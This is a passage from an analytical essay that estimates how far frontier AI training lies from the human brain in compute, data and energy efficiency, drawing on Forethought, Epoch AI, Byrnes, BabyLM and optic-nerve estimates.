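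The other inputs are assumptions:

- The person has taken in 300 million words by adulthood, at 1.4 tokens per word, which is the ratio in Kaplan and colleagues' training text.
- The person's brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and has performed 10^24 FLOP.
- Each AI system produces 10 tokens a second, and its training compute is 6ND, with nothing added for reinforcement learning.
- A hypothetical larger model has 10^12 active parameters and trained on 20 tokens for each.

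| Measure | Human | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (tokens) | 4 × 10^8 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Runtime compute (FLOP/s) | 10^15 | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 80,000 times as much language as the person and used ten times as much training compute, but it runs on a thousandth of the brain's FLOP/s. The larger model used about 50,000 times as much data as the person and 120 times as much training compute, and it runs on a fiftieth of the brain's FLOP/s.

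The data gap is much larger than the compute gap because the brain does far more computation for each word it takes in. Dividing 10^24 FLOP by 4 × 10^8 tokens gives about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs 3 × 10^11 for each token in training. The brain's figure is 8,000 times higher, so the 80,000-fold gap in data shrinks to a tenfold gap in compute. But most of what the brain does in those years isn't reading or listening, so counting only words overstates the person's data efficiency. Forethought instead allows one "data point" per second of life, or 10^9 in thirty years. By that count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still uses about 33,000 times as much data as a person.

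These ratios compare resources used. They would measure efficiency only if the person and the model ended up equally skilled, and the two plainly don't have the same skills. The runtime row has another problem, because a token is not a fixed amount of work. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens to answer a question that an expert answers in a sentence.

It makes more sense to count the computation for a whole task. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it generated about 130 million tokens to complete a suite of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, twice the median for other models. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the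 computation for reading the questions. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs that many in seven and a half hours. So even a model that generates unusually many tokens could be as efficient as a person at runtime, or much more efficient, at least on work it can do at all.

The estimate of the brain's speed is still the least reliable input. If 10^13 FLOP/s were enough to match the brain, the larger model would need twice as much compute as the brain to run, and its training would have used as much compute as about 12,000 lifetimes of human learning. The data row would stay the same.

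### Converting one kind of gain into another

Suppose a new method reaches the same loss with a quarter of the training compute. If it halves both the parameters and the tokens, the model takes half as much compute to run. If it needs a quarter of the parameters and just as many tokens, the model takes a quarter as much. These two cases match the range in Forethought's reading of the Chinchilla results, in which a 4-fold gain in training efficiency makes AI 2 to 4 times more efficient at runtime. However, a method that needed a quarter of the tokens and just as many parameters would save the same amount of training compute without reducing runtime compute, so 2-fold isn't a lower bound on the runtime gain.

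That conversion applies to downward gains. Forethought measures upward gains by asking how many extra copies of the old model would be equally useful for research. It estimates that doubling effective training compute is equivalent to doubling the number of copies twice, a compromise between 1.7 doublings from toy machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. At that rate, a 4-fold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to 16 times as many copies if the lab uses the gain upward, but only 2 to 4 times as many if downward. Forethought acknowledges that converting capability into a number of copies takes a lot of guesswork.

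Labs can also trade training compute for runtime compute without improving their software. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the rule of thumb that one OOM more of either saves about one OOM of the other, though the rate depends on the technique. Training a smaller model on more data can cut runtime compute by up to 0.7 OOMs but takes 1.2 OOMs more training compute. When answers are easy to check, generating many attempts and keeping the best can save 3 OOMs of training compute but takes up to 6 OOMs more runtime compute.

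MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one model needed 111,300 tokens, while another with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The second model probably used less than 14 times the compute to generate them, since a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. A comparison of training compute alone would leave out the compute used to generate these tokens.

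### One training run for many copies

Each human expert has to learn separately, whereas a lab can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

An inefficient learner can therefore need little training compute per worker. In Forethought's example, an AI system takes 10^28 FLOP to train. If the lab then runs the equivalent of a million researchers, each one's share of the training is 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the computation a human researcher's brain performs as the researcher grows up. The system would be 4 OOMs worse than the brain on training compute efficiency but 2 OOMs better on training compute per worker.

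Runtime costs don't shrink in this way, because every use adds to them, although Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. A lab with many users therefore has good reason to train beyond the scaling law's optimum. In Epoch AI's example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model. If it uses ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for running the model, its total falls from 101 units to 20 for the same performance. At the one-for-one rate, total compute is lowest when the lab uses equal amounts for each.

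So some of the gap in training compute between AI and the brain is deliberate. A developer would train quite differently if it wanted only one worker from a training run, which is all that raising a child produces.

### Energy is a property of the hardware too

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, which would make the brain about five times as efficient. But this comparison depends on the brain's speed, which is uncertain. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain performs between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, and at the low end chips are already more efficient.

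Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, correctly write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI for a lifetime of learning, but this comparison combines software and hardware efficiency. Over a billion seconds, a brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 10^12 joules, 50 times as much, excluding the energy used by cooling and idle chips. A factor of ten comes from the number of FLOP, which better software could reduce. The remaining factor of five comes from the energy used per FLOP, which depends on chip design.

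Landauer's principle applies to chips as well as brains. It sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature. Davidson and colleagues assume that a low-precision FLOP erases about 10 bits, which puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. That is about 6.5 OOMs beyond the chips of early 2025 and a little under 6 beyond the brain. They cite an estimate that current chip technology has room for a 200-fold improvement, or about 2 OOMs. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle pass Landauer's limit, but all of these would be hardware gains and don't add to the headroom for software.

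### Which measure the ceiling argument needs

The argument from the brain relies on training compute efficiency, which Forethought uses throughout its estimate of the ceiling. The important question is how capable a system developers can train with a fixed stock of chips.

The data gap can't substitute for the compute gap. A program that learned from as few words as a person does, but performed 80,000 times as much computation on each word as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would close that model's data gap and save no compute. Data efficiency matters if good data run short, which is a different constraint from a shortage of chips.

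The comparison assumes that the AI system and the brain are equally productive per FLOP, so a difference in runtime efficiency would change the result. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro could do everything a human expert does with a thousandth of the computation. At Epoch AI's one-for-one rate for trading runtime efficiency against training efficiency, its 3-OOM runtime advantage would outweigh its 1-OOM training disadvantage. Its software would then be better than the brain's overall, and the brain would no longer be evidence that AI software has room to improve. Nobody has shown that the model can do this, and Epoch AI expects each trade to hold over only a few OOMs. But at the same rate, even a tenfold runtime advantage would cut the gap between the system in Forethought's example and the brain from 4 OOMs to about 3.

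## How far frontier AI training is from the brain in compute

The headroom between an AI system and the brain comes from one subtraction. Let C_AI be the training compute of a system that can do an expert's work, and C_brain the lifetime learning compute of a person who can do the same work. Then:

headroom to the brain = log₁₀ C_AI − log₁₀ C_brain

Davidson et al. and Forethought both used 24 for the brain's term. They had to guess the other term because nobody had built such a system as of 2025.

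### From a hypothetical GPT-6 to the real one

In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues assumed that training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which gave them 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this is a 5,000-fold increase, or about 70-fold for each new version. Their figure for GPT-6 is 5 OOMs above 10^24 FLOP.

Six months later, Forethought instead defined the system as one that could replace every human researcher at an AI company. In what it called a "very toy calculation", Forethought set the training compute at 10^28 FLOP, which gives 4 OOMs of headroom, then widened this to 2 to 6 OOMs because both inputs were uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed would alone produce that whole spread. At 10^17 FLOP/s the headroom is 28 − 26 = 2 OOMs, and at 10^13 FLOP/s it is 28 − 22 = 6. Forethought's range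 therefore allows for little error in the 10^28 figure.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The New York Times put its training at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, up from 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). That is about a hundredth of what Davidson and colleagues had assumed for GPT-6, so the estimated gap between frontier training and the brain is 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of 5. The pattern of 70-fold increases had already failed with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this partly to market pressure, which discouraged OpenAI from spending more time and compute before the release.

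Other estimates for 2026 are similar. In the LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, a commenter estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the electricity a lab might have available. A supply of 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* uses the same number for 2026 and projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, was somewhat smaller at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make the headroom 2.7 OOMs.

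The calculation for Claude Mythos covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning. If a lab uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total doubles and the headroom grows by 0.3 OOMs. Even ten times the pretraining compute would add only about 1 OOM.

Training compute figures usually leave out experiments. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. A comparison with one human lifetime should count only the final run, because a child doesn't repeat the evolutionary trial and error that produced the human brain.

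Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, labs would get from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP in about 17 months, and the subtraction would then give 4 OOMs of headroom instead of 3, even though using more compute doesn't make the software worse. The subtraction measures a gap in learning only if C_AI is the least compute current software needs to produce an expert's ability. The gap is 3 OOMs at most if GPT-6 Astra can already do everything an expert researcher does, but 4 if the same software would need 10^28 FLOP to get there.

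### When the headroom disappears

The table below subtracts three values for the brain from three values for AI training. The lowest brain value uses the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 FLOP/s. The highest uses 10^19 FLOP/s, the lower of Carlsmith's two limits based on Landauer's principle. All three brain values assume a billion seconds of learning.

| AI training compute | Brain: 10^22 FLOP | Brain: 10^24 FLOP | Brain: 10^28 FLOP |
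|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | −1 OOM |
| 10^28 FLOP (Forethought) | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 0 OOMs |
| 10^29 FLOP (Davidson and colleagues) | 7 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 1 OOM |

A zero means that AI training is already as efficient as a human lifetime of learning, and −1 means that it is ten times more efficient. In either case, software might still have plenty of room to improve, but the brain would not be evidence of it.

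For GPT-6 Astra, the headroom is zero if the brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s. A straight line between Carlsmith's probabilities for 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s gives a chance of up to 30% that matching the brain takes more than 10^18, but this is a crude estimate and the true figure could be well below 30%.

### Does AI do as much per FLOP as an expert?

Forethought assumes that its AI system, once trained, matches a human expert for each unit of compute it runs on. Suppose instead that the system can do an expert's work, at an expert's pace, on R_AI FLOP/s, while the brain uses R_brain. At Epoch AI's one-for-one rate for trading runtime efficiency against training efficiency:

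adjusted headroom = log₁₀(C_AI / C_brain) − log₁₀(R_brain / R_AI)

If GPT-6 Astra needed 10^14 FLOP/s to do an expert's work and the brain uses 10^15, the headroom would be 3 − 1 = 2 OOMs.

An error of one OOM in the brain's speed, R_brain, changes the headroom by two OOMs, because C_brain is R_brain multiplied by a billion seconds and the error therefore affects both the training gap and the runtime comparison. If the brain's speed is 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the training gap shrinks to 2 OOMs, the AI system's runtime advantage grows to 2 OOMs, and the headroom is zero. If the speed is 10^14 FLOP/s, the headroom is 4 OOMs.

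Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters the model has, so outsiders can't calculate its R_AI. If it has 10^12 active parameters and generates 50 tokens a second, it would use 10^14 FLOP/s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In 40 minutes it would use 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in four minutes. So on any task that would take a person longer than four minutes, the model would need less computation than the person. This estimate leaves out the computation for processing screenshots and the tasks the model fails.

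The gap also depends on how long a model is allowed to think. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. Both scores come from the same training run, so a comparison that combined the higher score with the runtime compute of the lowest setting would overstate the model's efficiency.

Steven Byrnes made a rougher comparison in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He assumed that the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that a tenth of it does the kind of verbal and conceptual work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He put one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so by his estimate GPT-3 was ten times better than the brain at "thinking per FLOP". The formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives about that figure for the forward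 pass alone and 10^12 for both passes, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to about threefold.

It is hard to compare AI with the brain using a single compute ratio, because the ratio depends on the task. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play chess better than any human, though even a honeybee has about a billion synapses. In a remark that Byrnes discusses, Paul Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would be far better at science than people are. But GPT-3 couldn't do an expert's research however long it ran, and there are still jobs that no current model can do with any amount of runtime compute.

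Most of the evidence suggests that AI needs less computation than a person for work it can do, so the parity assumption probably overstates the headroom. It is hard to say by how much, but a factor of 10 would not be surprising.

Forethought's numbers are at least consistent with each other. A model a thousand times larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro would use about 10^15 FLOP/s, the assumed speed of the brain, to generate ten tokens a second. Training it on the same 33 trillion tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 10^28 FLOP. A developer following the Chinchilla scaling law would train a model of that size on far more data, which would take even more compute.

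### Broader than any expert, and weaker in places

A frontier model is trained on text from almost every field that people write about, whereas a human expert only had to master one. Some of the model's training compute therefore went toward knowledge that the expert doesn't have, and a fair comparison should exclude that compute.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much of the training is useful in every field. Suppose a share *s* of the compute goes into things all experts need, such as language and reasoning, and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 specialities. A model trained for only one speciality would need *s* + (1 − *s*)/1000 of the full amount. If *s* is one half, that cuts the compute by about half and the headroom by only 0.3 OOMs. If *s* is a tenth, the headroom falls by about 1 OOM. The adjustment could close a gap of 3 OOMs only if the specialities had almost nothing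 in common, which seems unlikely, since fields such as chemistry and chemical engineering overlap and many others share tools such as algebra.

Byrnes guesses that a large language model stores about 100 times as much linguistic information as an adult brain. He doesn't think we can infer much about ability from this, because in his view people outperform AI mainly when they don't know how to do something and have to figure it out. If he is right, a narrower model would need less compute but be no closer to an expert at figuring out unfamiliar tasks. If broad knowledge does make a model a better researcher, that benefit is already included in how much work the model does per FLOP, and subtracting it here would count it twice.

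Uneven ability is a bigger problem for the subtraction. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer work. No single value of C_AI fits both. In mathematics, a smaller training run with the same software might have been enough to match an expert. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the headroom there would be only 2 OOMs. Where the model still trails people, matching them would take more than 10^27 FLOP, so the headroom is more than 3 OOMs, assuming that extra compute would fix the weakness and that the problem isn't a lack of data.

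For the question of whether AI can take over AI research, the relevant C_AI is the compute needed for the hardest skill the job requires, not an average of these figures. A system that designs brilliant experiments but can't tell when one has gone wrong still needs human help. This is a good reason to tie the estimate to a job, as Forethought did, rather than to a particular model. It is also why 10^28 FLOP remains a reasonable guess even though a model trained with 10^27 FLOP already beats experts at some things.

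### Byrnes's one graphics card

Byrnes thinks the gap is much larger than any of this suggests. In a 2023 post, he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate is for three years after people generally know how to build such a system, which gives engineers time to make it efficient.

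He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons and takes the lower part of the range, 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, counting each as 1 FLOP. He then divides by about 100, on the assumption that running the brain's learning method directly takes less compute than simulating neurons, but admits he gives this number "without justification".

He later added an example from video games. A programmer who wanted to imitate the Super Nintendo console perfectly struggled to make the games run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz. Less faithful imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The 120-fold difference in clock speed between the two kinds of PC shows that a factor of 100 is possible, but not that it applies to brains.

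Byrnes treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, and the RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13. The 108 people who had answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times higher, for a system that Byrnes thought would have to meet a much lower standard. Yudkowsky thought the requirement was possibly lower than Byrnes's limit, saying he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers eventually got general intelligence running on a home computer from 1995.

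Byrnes again uses the human case to estimate the compute needed to train such a system from the compute needed to run it. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as a year of use. That looks too high for current models. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 300,000 times as much compute as running one copy for a year at ten tokens a second, which is still far above the human ratio of 20.

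At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years of learning take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 4.2 OOMs less than GPT-6 Astra's training. With the extra factor of 100, they take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the headroom is 6.2 OOMs. The claim about a single card depends heavily on that factor, because an RTX 4090 at full speed would need 24 years to perform 6 × 10^22 FLOP but three months to perform 6 × 10^20. So training on one card is practical only if the factor of 100, which Byrnes didn't justify, is about right. Without it, training would take a hundred cards three months, which many universities could afford.

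The argument is weaker on memory. Byrnes assumed that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of information found in a language model, and that this part would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That is about four times the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

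Byrnes also conceded that a learner needs much more storage than its final knowledge takes up, perhaps because it has to track a huge number of hypotheses about the world, most of which turn out to be wrong. That would explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and compressing it than by training a small one. It also means that a card with enough memory to run the finished system could have too little to train it.

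Jacob Cannell, who has written forecasts based on brain computation, argued that training would take around 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory required, not the arithmetic. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell also objected that compressing the brain's memories so tightly would greatly increase the computation needed to use them. Byrnes answered by comparing GPT-3 with the cortex, a comparison in which the model with the more compact memory also did more thinking per FLOP. Needing 1,000 chips would affect the price of the hardware more than the headroom, because chips bought for their memory don't have to perform more FLOP.

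Another reply, in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, does affect the number of FLOP. The commenter accepted 10^14 spikes a second but pointed out that they are sparse, with only a few scattered synapses active at any moment. Graphics chips reach their advertised speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers and using each number many times after fetching it from memory. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second. If every spike needed one new byte, the card could handle only a hundredth of the brain's spikes, and closing that gap would use up all of Byrnes's factor of 100.

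Byrnes listed the ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss at least one important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

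## How much less data humans need

The gap in data should be easier to measure than the gap in compute, since people can at least count words.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compares how much data humans and AI models learn from. He estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference.

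A ratio of a million is near the top of the plausible range. Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a human is a little low, since 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day over 18 years comes to 210 million words, or nearly 300 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, which is 75,000 and 200,000 times Patel's figure. A ratio of a million would take 200 trillion tokens. Closed labs may use that many, but they don't publish the number. Some people also take in far fewer words than Patel assumes. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children under four hear a few million adult words a year, or only tens of millions by age 12 at that rate.

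Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, gave a much lower figure of about a thousandfold in a conversation among leaders of Google's Gemini project, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Dean and Patel are probably counting different things. Patel estimates that adding everything a person sees, hears and feels would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Dividing the same AI training sets by that total gives a gap of about a thousand, matching Dean's figure. The Gemini leaders also attributed human efficiency to people's interaction with the physical world and the richer feedback they get from it, both of which a word count leaves out.

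### Models with a child's share of words

Researchers have also tried training models on only as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition announced in December 2022 (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025), has a main limit of 100 million words. That is close to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years (*The BabyLM Challenge*, The Transmitter, 2025). A smaller track allows 10 million.

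The 2025 round also limited repetition by capping main-track training at a billion words, counting repeats, which is ten passes through the full budget. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and in 2024 the teams that could run more passes had scored higher.

The results on grammar are surprisingly good. One test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical, and the model should assign the grammatical one a higher probability. Some BabyLM models did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. They did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, and barely beat guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. Another team found that models trained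 on 100 million words were far worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant.

The average scores on language tasks also show how much the training method matters:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with ordinary training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
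| Best new entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so the better method more than made up for having a tenth of the data. The organisers meant GPT-2 as a naive baseline, though, and a method that helps at this scale may do little for a model trained on trillions of tokens. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry in 2025 beat GPT-BERT.

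The 2026 round has kept the 100-million-word limit and added a multilingual track, introduced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) says the track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the track was 80.75% as of September. It also describes a small French model that scored 85.97% on a French test of the same kind, but the two tests use different sentences, so the higher score doesn't mean the French model has learned its language better.

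BabyLM matches the child's data but not the child's computation. The larger GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats, which takes about 10^18 FLOP. In 13 years, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 350,000 times as many. So the competition doesn't test what a model could learn from 100 million words with a child's amount of computation. Charpentier and colleagues found little relation between compute and scores in the two text-only tracks, but every entry used far less compute than a brain.

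### What babies see and hear

The August 2026 press article *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, who says toddlers begin producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, he says, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". This is compatible with the good grammar scores, because a model can recognise the better of two sentences without being able to write sensible ones.

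Frank also worked on *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which trained two kinds of model on what babies see as well as what they hear. The training data was 863 hours of video, with speech, from cameras that 31 children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Both kinds of model scored near chance at matching words and sentences to pictures, even though the test used only vocabulary from the training data. When trained instead on a similar amount of captioned photographs, the models came close to CLIP, a standard model that learned from images and captions across the web.

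The main difference between the captioned photographs and the baby video is how well the words match the images. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may be talking about lunch while the baby looks at a toy. Lin and colleagues measured the match by comparing real pairs of words and images with shuffled pairs. The captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the baby video 0.01, where 0 means the real pairs match no better than the shuffled ones.

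This is good evidence that children learn from a kind of data that current methods can hardly use. It is much weaker evidence about how much data they need. A toddler who is awake for 12 hours a day lives through 863 hours in about ten weeks, which is less time than any child takes to learn to talk.

### Counting the optic nerve

Patel's figure for sensory data is a rough guess. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented a more detailed estimate in a 2024 lecture at Harvard, based on the optic nerve fibres that connect the eyes to the brain. He assumed 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life, which makes 1.15 × 10^15 bytes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens at 2 bytes each receives 2 × 10^13 bytes, so a four-year-old has seen about 57 times as much data. At the same rate, a 12-year-old has seen about 170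 times as much.

LeCun's rate of 80 bits a second per fibre is too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina, with about a million output fibres, sends about 10 million bits a second, or about 10 per fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second may add only about 20% more information.

The figures for text also need updating. The largest training sets for open models now have about 4 × 10^13 tokens. But because text is predictable, a token of about four characters carries only about 4 bits of information, even though it takes 16 bits to store.

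| To age 12 | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual signal (bits per second) | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Waking seconds | 1.7 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Total visual input (bits) | 2.8 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| Text training set (tokens) | 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Bits per token | 16 | 4 |
| Total text (bits) | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Visual input ÷ text | 170 | 15 |

On the corrected figures, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as a frontier text corpus contains. If each token is counted as 16 bits, the ratio is about 4. Hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might double the child's total. By this count, people don't learn from less data than models do.

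The ratio of 15 is probably too high, because a child spends most of the day looking at the same rooms and faces. Koch and colleagues measured how much information the fibres carry from moment to moment, which includes what a good learner could have predicted from the day before. The 4 bits per token, by contrast, already exclude much of what is predictable in text. If 99% of the visual signal were predictable from earlier days, the ratio would fall to 0.15, but the true percentage is unknown.

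Patel's estimate is also far lower than the optic-nerve estimate. Patel's 100 billion sensory tokens by age 18 come to about 260 tokens per waking second. At 4 bits per token, the corrected visual signal is 3 million tokens per second, over 10,000 times as many. Many frontier models also train on images and video, so a full comparison would have to include that data.

### Learning without sight or hearing

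Patel argues that the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart, because people who are blind or deaf may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel doesn't cite a study, though few people would dispute the general point. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a university degree and wrote books.

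Steven Byrnes thinks that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, though he gave the figure from memory and noted that the right way to calculate it is controversial. If he is right, a child born blind gets less than a hundredth of the usual data, which lowers the ratio of 15 to about 0.15. Blind children still learn to reason roughly as well as anyone else, so most of the visual signal can't be essential for learning to reason.

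But losing 99% of the bits may mean losing much less than 99% of what there is to learn. A blind child can still learn by touch that objects are solid, that they fall, and that they stay where someone left them. Through hearing, the child can learn language and a good deal about the surrounding space. A deafblind child relies much more on touch, but can still handle objects and learn a language through the hands. The evidence counts strongly against using the full optic-nerve figure to explain why models need so much text. But it doesn't show that a person could learn from 200 million tokens of text alone, which is closer to what a text-only model has to do.

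Patel also claims, less convincingly, that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. Signing is language too, and a deaf child in a signing family may get plenty of it.

### Learning to drive

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and Byrnes estimates 30. Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is 6.7 million hours, about 330,000 times the teenager's 20 hours, and Tesla's is 330 million hours, about 17 million times as much as the teenager's.

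The teenager has also had 16 years to learn how objects move, what people tend to do and what signs mean. Counting all 93,000 waking hours of those years as training reduces the ratios to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel puts this version of the gap at 3 to 4 OOMs or more, which fits Tesla's mileage but fits Waymo's only if its billions of simulated miles are included. Even these ratios may be too high, because the companies don't necessarily train on every mile their cars drive, and a thousand miles of empty motorway teach very little. The companies also want software that crashes less often than experienced adults, whereas a teenager with 20 hours of practice is a poor driver.

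The software also has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same skill, so part of the gap in data may come from the computer's limited memory rather than the learning method.

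Byrnes thinks that driving is still a fair example even after counting the teenager's earlier experience. No existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and simulated worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours at the wheel. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The limited computer memory in a car doesn't fully explain why nobody has shown such a system, since a company could demonstrate one in a data centre. But nobody has run this experiment at full scale, so the lack of such a system is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be.

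The gap looks similar in robotics. Patel points out that people can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. Yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended tasks.

### Learning something new after pretraining

The teenager starts driving with years of experience, so the fairest comparison is with a model that has finished pretraining. Such a model can often learn a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses new information in its input while its parameters stay the same.

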